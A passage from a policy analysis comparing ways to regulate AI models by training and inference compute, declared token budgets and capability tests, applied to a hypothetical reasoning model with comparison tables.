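Ansari argues that none of these needs a research breakthrough. The first looks easiest, because providers already count reasoning tokens. He notes that Google also lets callers choose among four thinking levels for its Gemini 3 models, and he expects that providers could soon comply with a duty to keep token records. It is less certain that the records would be honest. Of the six combinations of adversary and resources to which token accounting applies, Ansari rates it adequate in three, partly adequate in one and inadequate in two.

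A limit on each call is also a poor measure of how much inference agents use, since they may make hundreds of calls in one task. If an agent makes 500 calls of 1 million tokens each, the declared maximum is 1 million tokens, though the task uses 500 million. The provider would have to declare a budget for the whole task, but it can only guess which calls belong to the same task when the agent's software runs on the customer's machines.

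Caparelli Piochi's proposal to keep the model's reasoning could leave auditors with a complete but misleading record, since displayed reasoning isn't always faithful. He wants providers to disclose training methods that make this worse, but he accepts that ensuring faithful reasoning is still an open research problem. Unfaithful reasoning is still useful for a threshold, though, because it shows how many tokens the model used.

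The test reform does the most to close the gap that compute thresholds leave. Noam Brown's call for curves of performance against compute leads to a similar rule, in which regulators specify a dangerous capability and the inference budget at which they measure it. For example, a law might apply stricter rules to any model that solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. This approach needs no exchange rate between training and inference compute, because evaluators measure the effect of the extra inference. It also treats small and large models alike if they can do the same harm.

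Erben and colleagues would still not replace compute thresholds with benchmark scores. Tests come late, developers can game them, and a developer might submit a different version of the model from the one it sells. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and on how the model reasons, and a model may fail a test only because the evaluators didn't try hard enough. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks and standardising the prompts. A stated token budget would standardise one more condition, but someone would have to choose the budget.

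Two of the three providers that Ansari examined most closely publish capability results, but a regulator relying on them needs enough access to repeat the tests at the same budget. Caputo would also have regulators monitor inference compute, data and advances in algorithms. This might show them where capability is growing without requiring a single cut-off, though they would still need a rule for when duties begin.

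### What each rule does with Model A

The table applies each proposal to Model A when it uses 50,000 tokens per answer. It assumes that Model A has had reasoning training, because without that training it could hardly make good use of so many tokens.

| Proposal | Does it cover Model A? | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Inference counted towards the training total | Yes | Training total, normal and actual inference, exchange rate for the task |
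| Weighted sum of logarithms | Yes, with weights of 1 and 0.7 | Training total, inference per task, agreed weights |
| Lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP for reasoning models | Yes, at any budget | Training total, kind of post-training |
| Threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the top 10 to 20 models | No | Training totals of the leading models |
| Draft treaty limits | Yes, by prohibiting the training run | Plans for the run, with post-training measured separately |
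| Company spending or revenue | Only if the developer is large | Company accounts |
| Declared inference budget | It reveals the budget but doesn't classify the model | Largest budget offered, per task |
| Capability tests at a stated budget | Only if Model A is dangerous at that budget | Test results, and whether users can exceed the tested budget |

The rules that cover Model A because of its 50,000 tokens require information that isn't in its training records. The lower threshold doesn't require that information because it is based on the assumption that every reasoning model will use a lot of inference compute. It therefore covers Model A even if all the model's users ask for short replies.

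Under the two counting rules, the result also depends on the exchange rate, which nobody has measured well. Model A is above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at all four exchange rates, but the choice of rate could decide whether it exceeds California's threshold of 10^26. At a rate of 2, Model A counts as 9 × 10^25 and falls below that threshold, while at 1.4 it is well over. A developer would presumably argue for a rate of 2 and a worried regulator for 1.4, and the evidence from 2023 supports either.

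A capability test could contradict all of these estimates. The exchange rates come mostly from benchmarks in fields like science and mathematics. Model A might match a much larger model on those benchmarks and still fail at every step of planning a biological attack, or it might be unusually good at hacking for its size. The counting rules would overestimate its dangerous capabilities in the first case and underestimate them in the second.

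### Timing, checking, harmless models and later use

The next table compares the proposals on how early they apply, how well outsiders can check them, how many harmless models they cover, and what happens when people later use a model differently. It groups the two counting rules, and it groups the declared budget with the tests that depend on it.

| Proposal | Usable before release? | Can outsiders check it? | Harmless models covered | Later changes in use |
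|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting inference | Only with a planned maximum | Training yes, inference only with the provider's logs | Potentially hundreds | Raises the total, if anyone reports the change |
| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Yes | Training total yes, kind of post-training less easily | Many | Allows for heavy use in advance |
| Top 10 to 20 models | Yes, before training | Fairly well | Few | Ignores them |
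| Draft treaty limits | Yes, before training | Poorly for small clusters | Very many | Limits the models, not their use |
| Company spending or revenue | Yes | Yes, with audited accounts | All models of a few large companies | Covers the company's own services |
| Declared budgets and tests | After training, before release | Yes, with access to repeat the tests | Few, if the tests are good | Needs new tests when budgets rise |

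No proposal does well on every criterion. A rule that applies before training can't use information about how people will run the finished model, so it has to either ignore heavy inference or assume it. If it assumes heavy inference, it covers many harmless models. How much that matters depends on the duties the rule imposes. Requiring the developer of a harmless model to spend a few thousand dollars on tests is a minor nuisance, while prohibiting the model takes away something useful. Ord's lower threshold would therefore be much easier to defend as a trigger for testing than for the full set of European duties.

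Used that way, several of the proposals could be combined. Before release, Model A's developer would report the model's total training compute and the compute used for reasoning training. It would then declare the largest budget it planned to offer, say 50,000 tokens per task, and evaluators would test the model at that budget. The developer would have to repeat the tests before raising the limit to, say, 5 million tokens. This doesn't require an exchange rate between training and inference compute, or records of what individual customers do. A company-level rule could add supervision of models that large laboratories never release.

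The sequence depends on a provider setting and enforcing the limit. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers disclose the inference budget in the model's documentation, but a person who downloads the model can ignore that budget. Evaluators would have to base their budget on what an attacker could afford. At the prices used for Model A, $1,000 buys about a billion tokens, 20 times AISI's limit for a single attempt at its hacking tasks.
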